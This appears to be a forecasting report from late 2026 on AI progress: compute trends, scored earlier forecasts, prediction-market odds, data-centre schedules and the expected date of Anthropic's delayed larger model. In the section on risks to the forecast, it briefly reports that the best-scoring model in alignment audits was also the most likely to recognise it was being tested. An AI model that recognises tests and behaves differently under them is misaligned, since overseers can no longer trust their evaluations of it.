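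The experiment's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of Anthropic's ceiling, and many improvements work better at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes methods that help little or not at all in small runs but help more as training compute increases. The experiment also left out anything laboratories keep secret. It is therefore weak evidence against sixfold progress at the frontier, but good evidence that data account for much of the gain.

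A sixfold yearly gain from better methods is about 2.6 doublings. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or 2.1 doublings, so better methods would account for about 55% of the combined growth. If the largest runs are now growing only 1.7-fold a year, that share rises to 77%. *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% or 80%. On any of these figures, a forecaster who tracks only chips misses at least half of the growth.

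### Do large sites still predict anything?

One reading of the disclosure is that new data centres no longer help much in predicting when a better model will appear, because dozens of sites could supply 10^26 FLOP in a few months. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any single run above that level. backslashN argues that the same fact undermines proposals to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous models could come from clusters too small to attract attention.

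The other reading is that the largest models still require large sites. Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's next big run would take 100,000 H100s about 15 months, well beyond the 8.6 months that Epoch AI considers the longest worthwhile run. A million H100s would take about six and a half weeks. Better methods don't remove the advantage of size, because a company can apply them to a large run as well as a small one. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. By his figures, a company using them could match Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP but would need more to match Fable 5.2.

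Large sites also support the research that makes training more efficient. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, and laboratories use it to test new methods, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. If many improvements appear only at scale, as Davidson describes, researchers can't find them all with small experiments. Laboratories need the same chips to serve customers, and Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

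The second reading fits the evidence better but supports weaker forecasts. A company's total computing capacity affects how quickly its research advances and how large a model it can serve. The size of its largest site limits its largest training run, at least while it trains at one site. Neither figure is enough to predict when a model like Opus 4.6 would appear, because Anthropic could probably have trained that model on a small fraction of the chips it already had.

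Forecasters could say more if they knew how much compute was used to train each model. OpenAI and Anthropic both plotted their losses against time. Raschka asked for OpenAI's chart to be redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

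## How dated forecasts have scored: backtests, experts and prediction markets

A forecaster can make almost any method fit the past, so dated predictions published before the event are a fairer test. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six forecasting methods and used one to make such predictions.

### Six routes to a benchmark score

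Three of the methods start from a model's release date and three from its training compute. A forecaster can use either one to predict the benchmark score directly, or first predict a measure of general capability and convert that into a benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures. One was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The other was the main pattern shared by a model's scores on several benchmarks, which resembles the single dimension behind the ECI.

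Raw training compute can mislead, because developers balance model size and training data differently. The study adjusts for this with a published formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

Loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

*E* is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and researchers fitted the other constants to past training runs. Pimpale and colleagues calculated how much compute a model with the best balance of size and data would need to reach each model's predicted loss. This method therefore assigns a small model trained on a very large amount of data less compute than its developer used.

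The researchers backtested six methods on models from a public leaderboard. The method that predicts Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating, came second, and they used it for their real forecasts. Release dates and Elo ratings were public for almost every frontier model, whereas most developers no longer published training compute. Their choice of release date is therefore weak evidence that it predicts better than compute. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the backtest gives little indication of how the methods perform a year ahead.

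The forecasts covered agents, models that use software tools to complete tasks. A model's score depends on the tools and instructions it gets, so the study made separate forecasts for simple and elaborate set-ups. The simple set-up gave the model two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple set-up and 62% with the best public one.

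Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026 of 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with a better one. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the higher forecast. It had already reported in September that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% with only a command shell and a file editor, 23 points above the lower forecast. Anthropic's test may have allowed more steps than the study's, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

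Almost all the models the forecasts were based on came out before reasoning models. The study warned that reasoning training could make progress faster than forecast, even for the better set-ups. This training probably taught models to do much of what elaborate set-ups had previously done for them, which would explain why the gap between simple and elaborate set-ups nearly closed.

The forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, were too low for both set-ups, at 55% and 66%. The best result at the end of 2025 was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

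The study's ranges were wide when it predicted dates instead of scores. It predicted that models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. It predicted that they would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026, with a range of almost eight years.

### Most people expected too little

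In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months typically took six to 18.

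| What was forecast | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
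| Solution of a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had expected faster progress than most on both benchmarks, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people, the researchers' median forecast for maths was about 28 years too late.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors in his forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. On the logistic curve used for the ECI, a rise from 2% to 4% is about three and a half times as large as a rise from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who extends a benchmark's early scores in a straight line will therefore underestimate later scores.

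These misses are correlated, because anyone who expected the faster trend to fade would have guessed too low on maths, programming and time horizons at once. The record is therefore strong evidence that forecasters misjudged this period, but weaker evidence that they will always underestimate progress.

Some forecasters did much better over a single year. In a survey analysed by Epoch AI, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. The median was also about right on RE-Bench and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. On Cybench it was 62%, which was 20 points too low and slightly worse than the 66% that Pimpale and colleagues forecast. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, it was 60%. Epoch AI first reported the actual score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

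OpenAI's o3 had already raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which may have helped the respondents. Even so, in August 2025 Todd forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 than the respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has graded its own year-ahead predictions since 2018. It counts 33 of 69 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. This 48% hit rate is a weak measure of skill, because a forecaster can raise it by choosing safer predictions. Forecasts that include probabilities are easier to score fairly.

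### Betting on a release date

Few public records exist of release-date forecasts made months ahead, and most of the surviving figures come from Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket. Metaculus users submit probabilities without betting, Manifold users bet play money, and Polymarket users bet real money.

GPT-5 attracted the most forecasters, with 1,229 on Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5* (2023). Their final median, from the last days or weeks before the release, was 14 August 2025, a week after the actual date of 7 August. Metaculus also gives the crowd a "baseline score", which averages its performance over the life of a question. Spreading the probability evenly over all the allowed dates would score zero, and the crowd scored only 7.0. A similar question about public availability ended with a median of 12 August and a score of 11.6. Forecasters therefore knew roughly when GPT-5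 was coming by the end, but for much of the previous two years they did little better than chance.

Press reports were sometimes less accurate. In March 2024 Business Insider, citing two people familiar with the plans, reported that GPT-5 would probably arrive that summer. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims* (2024) resolved to "no", and the model came out about a year later than reported.

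Forecasters made the opposite mistake with GPT-6, expecting it later than it came. In October 2025, the Metaculus estimate on exmateriae's *When will OpenAI release GPT-6* (2025) was 9 March 2027. Metaculus also listed the GPT-6 forecast beside H559's *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5* (2023), where its median was 6 May 2027 in September and moved from 27 May to 19 March in November. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, six to nine months before any of these dates. Forecasters had put less than a 25% chance on a launch that early. But the GPT-6 question had only 15 to 17 forecasters, far fewer than the GPT-5 question.

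Traders bet on whether a model would be released by a deadline, not on its exact release date. In April 2026, traders on Polymarket gave GPT-6 an 84% chance of release by the end of the year, according to Orrery's *Will GPT-6 be released by December 31, 2026*. 商傳媒's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026) reported odds of about 78% in July for release by 30 September, which had fallen to 72% by 19 August. The table also includes two Manifold markets, *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026* and *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6"*, and a Polymarket contract from Miller's *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (2026).

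| Event | Date of odds | Odds | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 before February 2026 | April 2025 | 95% | Yes |
| GPT-6 before June 2026 | March 2026 | 14% | No |
| GPT-6 by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | 84% | Yes |
| GPT-6 by 30 September 2026 | July 2026 | 78% | Yes |
| GPT-6 by 15 September 2026 | 19 August 2026 | 59% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 | About 16 April 2026 | 64% | Yes |

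The markets favoured the right answer in all six cases. The squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0), a common measure of accuracy, averaged 0.07, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. That is a good score, but four of the six cases concern the same model, the sample includes only the odds that happened to be available, and several of the deadlines were generous.

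Much of the information reached traders late. The odds for GPT-5.5 rose from 64% to 93% after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the model came out on the day of the deadline. In May 2026, Orrery's *Gemini 3.5 released by May 31* put the odds at 83%, up from about 6% a week earlier.

Heavy trading doesn't mean these markets identify a release date early. Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released* lists $13.5 million of trading on the exact release day, including $9.3 million on the correct one, 18 November 2025. Yet that contract rose by 35 cents on the dollar in its last recorded change, so traders were far from certain shortly before the launch. At the start of the month, traders on Manifold's *On what DAY will Gemini 3 be released* (2025) had put the total probability of a release from 3 to 10 November at about 12%, correctly judging a launch that soon to be unlikely.

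Grok 5 has no outcome to score yet, though it has already missed several of Musk's announced dates.

### One model, several release dates

Any leading company can set a capability record, so a delay at one may barely affect when the next record is set. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 took the ECI record on 1 September anyway. The release date of a named model depends on decisions inside one company, and those decisions involve politics, business and culture. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that well-known AI forecasters have done much better on technical progress than on these subjects.

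Safety tests caused the August delay. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber abilities. By OpenAI's definition, such a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Outsiders could not have predicted the test result from chip counts or benchmark trends.

Government reviews don't provide a firm date either. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American review before Astra's release was voluntary and was not official clearance. Europe had no check before release.

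The model's name was also uncertain. OpenAI introduced Astra on 1 August through the model's solutions to open maths problems, but did not confirm that it would be called GPT-6. Polymarket's *GPT-6 released by* market carries automatically written notes that link falls in the odds to this uncertainty about the name. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that a much better OpenAI model would arrive in September and still have lost a bet on GPT-6 if the company had chosen another name.

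Question writers try to prevent this. For GPT-5, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023) accepted a successor to GPT-4 under any name but excluded an update such as GPT-4.5. Polymarket's rules for GPT-6 were similar. Under such rules, someone still has to decide whether a renamed model is a successor or an update.

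Astra also reached customers in stages. On 3 September, most people could not use it yet (Schoon, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*). A day later, it began reaching business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI released two other models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September, and announced "GPT-6 for everyone" on 7 October. A forecast of "by 30 September" was therefore right if release means the first paid access, but wrong if it means access for everyone.

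Prediction markets differ on what counts as a release. The Polymarket rules accepted an open beta or an open waiting list but not private access. Manifold required GPT-5 to be available to anyone willing to pay in at least four of nine listed countries, and did not count a smaller version released first. Traders can disagree even when the rules are detailed. In 2025 they bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its own American platform by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) describes how traders disagreed over whether the platform was "live" after the company opened it to a small group of testers.

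Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users in April 2026. About two months later, it released Fable 5, which probably has the same base model, to the public. A forecaster who expected that level of capability in April was right about the technology but about two months early for public release. In September, Anthropic again split access, releasing Fable 5.1 generally and offering Mythos 5.1 through its restricted Project Glasswing, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

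Companies may also time releases against their rivals. Astra came out two days after Fable 5.1. OpenAI's flagship releases had been about 53 days apart, so one would land within two days of Fable 5.1 by chance about 9% of the time. That is weak evidence of deliberate timing, especially since the example stands out only because the dates were close.

### A baseline from past intervals

A forecast is useful only if it does better than a simple guess. One such guess is that a company will take as long to release its next model as it took to release the last one. The table shows this guess for several series of models.

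| Company and series | Last interval | Next release predicted | Actual release | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 33 months | GPT-5 in December 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months too late |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | GPT-6 in January 2028 | September 2026 | 16 months too late |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 | 77 days | Next flagship on 24 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 3 weeks too late |
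| Anthropic, Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 84 days | Next Fable on 24 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 15 days too late |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 3 to Grok 4 | 5 months | Grok 5 in December 2025 | Unreleased in early December 2026 | About a year too early so far |

The rule works much better for frequent updates than for new generations. From GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to Astra, OpenAI's five release intervals were 56, 28, 49, 77 and 56 days. Predicting each interval from the one before would have given an average error of about three and a half weeks. Using the average of all earlier intervals would have reduced the error to about two and a half weeks.

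The answer also depends on which models count. AI Forecast Ledger quotes a September 2026 report that Google had released three of its smaller Flash models in six weeks while updates to its larger Pro models seemed to be on hold. A forecast based on the intervals between Flash models would have predicted another Gemini model within weeks, but not a new frontier model. The two earlier Pro models that set ECI records, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, were released almost eight months apart.

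Metaculus forecasters beat the interval-rule baseline on GPT-6. Their medians in autumn 2025 were six to nine months too late, compared with 16 months for the baseline. They evidently saw that OpenAI was moving faster than its last two generations implied, but underestimated how much faster. The baseline did well on GPT-5. Applied in March 2023, it would have been off by four months, whereas the press report a year later was off by about 12.

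Past release intervals can also provide odds to compare with a market's. On 19 August 2026, 41 days had passed since OpenAI released GPT-5.6. Three of the four previous intervals had lasted longer than that, at 49, 56 and 77 days. Counted from GPT-5.6's release, two of those three would end by 15 September and all three by 30 September. This gives baseline odds of 67% and 100% for a new release by those dates, compared with 59% and 72% on Polymarket. Extending the sample back to GPT-5, which adds a three-month wait for GPT-5.1, changes the baseline to 50% and 75%, within nine percentage points of the market on both dates.

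The traders' question was harder because they also had to predict the model's name and whether the public would have access. They knew about the safety delay, which was a good reason to be cautious, but this extra information did not clearly improve their forecast.

In the last few days before a release, markets can probably beat the baseline, because traders can react to leaks and the baseline uses only past release dates. Several months ahead, no method has a record of beating it consistently. A finished data centre doesn't show which model will come next or when it will be released, and forecasts of construction dates have also been wrong. The ECI line did well for several months, but it predicts when some company will reach a score, so its errors aren't directly comparable with those of release-date forecasts.

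A better test would record the odds three and six months before each deadline and score them alongside odds calculated from past intervals. It would also have to include models that never came out.

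## A forecast for 2027 from all the signals

As of 5 December 2026, the next record on the ECI could come soon, because laboratories already have stronger models than they have released. The first model from a larger generation than today's will take longer to arrive, since Anthropic has put off pretraining its next big model until January 2027.

### Sites due in 2027 and early 2028

In June 2026, Epoch AI listed the sites it expected to set records for computing capacity. In September, it published a similar list for IT power. The table combines the two lists, with a dash where neither gives a figure.

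| Site | Owner | User | Expected date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (expansion) | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | February 2027 | 1,531 MW | – |
| Goodnight | Google | Google DeepMind | October 2027 | – | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Not listed | Not listed | November 2027 | – | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion | Meta | Meta | January 2028 | 1,676 MW | 3.7 million |
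| New Carlisle (expansion) | Amazon | Anthropic | March 2028 | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | May 2028 | 2,263 MW | – |

The November update to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lowers the capacity figure for Hyperion to 1,632 MW and adds OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico, listed at 1,750 MW in 2028.

Epoch AI said in June that no site would have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expected Colossus 2 to have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, but the site has since reached 1.475 million. If the chips in the February expansion do as much arithmetic per watt as the existing ones, the total will be:

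1.475 million × 1,531 MW ÷ 1,246 MW ≈ 1.8 million

Goodnight would then be only about a tenth larger, which is well within the error of the estimates. It is also behind schedule. The first clearly larger data centre is therefore Cedar Rapids in November 2027, or Hyperion two months later.

The frontier models of 2027 will almost certainly come from sites that are already running. Even if Cedar Rapids opens on time, its first model would arrive between April and August 2028, based on the past lag of five to nine months between a new site and a documented model. The opening could also be late. Epoch AI expects its dates for record-setting sites to be right within three months 80% of the time, but it adds that future dates are less certain than past ones, and all six dates it gave in November 2025 slipped.

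### What the companies have in training

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pretraining delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

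The delay could grow. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running models for users) to safety work. With fewer people on those teams, each later stage could take longer too.

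One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. This is possible, given the company's unreleased November model. But moving 100 specialists is expensive, and a company would have little reason to do it if the delay were a normal gap between runs.

Anthropic has not published the size of the delayed run, so forecasters have to rely on guesses such as Vladimir Nesov's 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. In the same reply to backslashN, Nesov suggests that the strongest unreleased Claude could be a candidate for "Fable 5.5", a model of the current size pretrained from scratch with better methods. If so, Anthropic has a model to release while it trains the larger one.

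OpenAI also has an unreleased model, but its pretraining loss doesn't indicate when it will be released. The building schedule at Goodnight is no better a guide to Google's next Gemini. If Grok 5 arrives in January or February 2027 and beats Claude Opus 5.5, as Musk expects, it could still miss the ECI record, which is about five points above Opus 5.5.

### The record by mid-2027

A forecaster can project the ECI to 1 July 2027 in three ways, depending on the starting point and the slope.

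| Starting point | Points a year | Record on 1 July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's trend line (about 168 on 9 November 2026) | 14 | 177 |
| Fable 5.2's score (174 on 9 November 2026) | 14 | 183 |
| Fable 5.2's score | 26 | 191 |

If Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval keeps widening at the same rate, it will grow from 10 points wide in January 2027 to about 12 in July, when it will run from roughly 171 to 183. The record is already 174, so the bottom of that range is out of date.

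The fastest case comes from Anthropic's index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a graph of the company's scores over time, and *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend in that graph at 29 points a year. Fable 5.2 is 49.4 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Anthropic's index and 44 above it on Epoch AI's, so one Anthropic point equals about 0.89 Epoch AI points, and 29 points a year becomes about 26. The conversion is rough, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the faster trend properly.

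Forecasters disagree about which past rate of progress to extend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a LessWrong thread with a later comment on METR's report, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their rate of progress only once. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic in late 2025. Progress was roughly steady again after each change. On this view, forecasters should not expect the pace to keep increasing. But Anthropic now sets most of the records and improves faster than OpenAI did, so the overall record could still rise by more than 14 points a year.

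Dprkay prefers another explanation, a large jump with the first Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Fitting one steep line through such a jump will overestimate later progress.

The unreleased models help narrow the range. Anthropic's November model scores 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 on the company's index, which puts it at about 180 on Epoch AI's. A model that strong exists seven months before the target date, so Anthropic or a competitor will probably have released one by then. A reasonable central estimate for 1 July is therefore 183, with an 80% range of 177 to 191.

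The date of the next record is easier to forecast than its size. The probability of a new record is about 85% by 31 March 2027 and 95% by the end of June. The longest gap between records since the first reasoning model was 104 days, and by 31 March, 142 days will have passed since Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's trend line doesn't reach 174 until late April, but it leaves out the unreleased models.

### When the larger Claude could arrive

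The date for Anthropic's delayed model comes from adding up the steps:

Release date = start of pretraining + (training compute ÷ computing done each month) + post-training and safety testing

Suppose pretraining starts on 15 January and uses 400,000 H100-equivalents, about half of New Carlisle. At 10^21 FLOP a month for each chip, the run takes:

1.5 × 10^27 ÷ (400,000 × 10^21) = 3.75 months

Pretraining would end in early May 2027. If it took about three months of the past lag of five to nine months, the remaining work took two to six months. Under a central assumption that this work takes three months, the release would come in early August 2027.

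Each row of the next table changes one assumption and shows how far the release date moves.

| Assumption | Central value | Earlier case | Later case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | 15 January | 1 January: 0.5 months earlier | 1 April: 2.5 months later |
| Size of the run (FLOP) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 0.75 × 10^27: 1.9 months earlier | 3 × 10^27: 3.8 months later |
| H100-equivalents used | 400,000 | 800,000: 1.9 months earlier | 250,000: 2.3 months later |
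| Post-training and safety testing | 3 months | 2 months: 1 month earlier | 6 months: 3 months later |

The forecast release date depends most on the size of the training run, which is also the assumption with the least evidence. Nesov recently cut his estimate of it by a factor of four. A run of the size he previously estimated, 6 × 10^27 operations, would take seven and a half months in 8-bit arithmetic on the same chips and delay the release until late November.

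The errors are unlikely all to point the same way. If they are independent, and each pair of cases covers about 80% of the possibilities, a forecaster can combine the shifts by adding their squares and taking the square root:

Earlier: √(0.5² + 1.9² + 1.9² + 1²) ≈ 2.9 months

Later: √(2.5² + 3.8² + 2.3² + 3²) ≈ 5.9 months

The 80% range therefore runs from mid-May 2027 to early February 2028. A bell curve stretched to fit that range gives a 29% chance of release by the end of June, 65% by the end of September and 85% by the end of December. These figures assume Anthropic finishes the model and sells it to the public. Reducing each by a tenth, to allow for the chance that Anthropic cancels the run or restricts the model as it did with Mythos Preview, gives about 25%, 60% and 75%.

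The index is only a weak check on this date. If the record rises 14 points a year from Fable 5.2's score, it would reach about 184 in early August. Anthropic's November model is probably within about four points of 184, so a larger model could plausibly set a record then. But smaller models could also reach 184 by that date, and the trend would look the same. At that pace the record rises only 1.6 points in six weeks, so a six-week delay would be too small to see in the scores.

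### What could break the forecast

Voluntary pacing is the most immediate risk, because it has already moved the starting date once. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow capability gains so that safety work could keep up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Pacing of that kind would also help forecasters, because they could read the conditions for the next run in advance instead of learning about an ad hoc delay only when a company announces it.

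Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has added a fixed 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. This should barely affect the August date, but it could add two weeks to each later generation if Anthropic depends heavily on its newest model for research.

Some evidence counts against a much longer pause. Kaplan reported that Anthropic's larger models behaved better in automated alignment audits. 机器之心 lists the scores as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, with lower scores being better. This gives Anthropic a safety argument for pretraining a bigger model. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

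Competitors may not slow down with Anthropic. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If only one company waits, its model arrives later, but another company may set the record at about the usual time. If they all agreed to wait, both that company's model and the record would come later.

New laws could have that effect. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants rules that would block training or deployment once models reach certain capability thresholds, unless safety and security have improved to match. He would also let American states go further than federal law in most areas, a position Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, so a company might face several limits at once. Amodei describes his proposals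 as an early outline, so a binding limit is unlikely to take effect before August and is a bigger risk for the models of 2028.

Some critics want a much longer slowdown than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If governments adopted anything close to this, past training times and release intervals would no longer be a useful guide to future releases.

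Tighter finance is a smaller risk for this model. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November stock-market listing, enough for about two gigawatts of data centre at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. In August, Epoch AI used Anthropic as a case study and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. The January run can also use chips that are already installed. A shortage of money would do more harm to sites such as Hyperion and Fairwater Wisconsin, where much of the spending is still to come.

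A new training method could instead make the ECI record rise earlier than forecast. With another threefold gain like the one Nesov attributes to 2026's methods, a company could match the delayed model with a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which 400,000 H100-equivalents could finish in about five and a half weeks. The January run would then matter much less.

### What to watch in early 2027

The forecast for the next record can be tested first. If no model beats Fable 5.2 by 21 February, the wait for a new record will be the longest since reasoning models appeared. If the record still stands on 31 March, forecasters should suspect that companies are holding back their best models and should lower the estimate for July.

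The size of the next record will help show which pace is right. The record would reach about 179 by 31 March at 14 points a year, or 184 at the faster pace. One score won't be enough to tell, but scores of 184 or more from two companies would be good evidence for the faster pace.

For the larger Claude, the most useful news would be a confirmed start date for pretraining. If Anthropic has not begun by April, an August release becomes very unlikely. The size of the run would be almost as useful to know. If it is 3 × 10^27 FLOP or more, the central release date moves to late November or later, unless Anthropic uses more chips than assumed.

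Satellite images matter less to the August date because New Carlisle already has enough chips. They are still useful for testing the claim that no site will be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. If images or permits showed in early spring that Cedar Rapids was about to reach its full 3.5 million H100-equivalents, that claim would be wrong, and a much larger training run could begin at least half a year earlier than expected.
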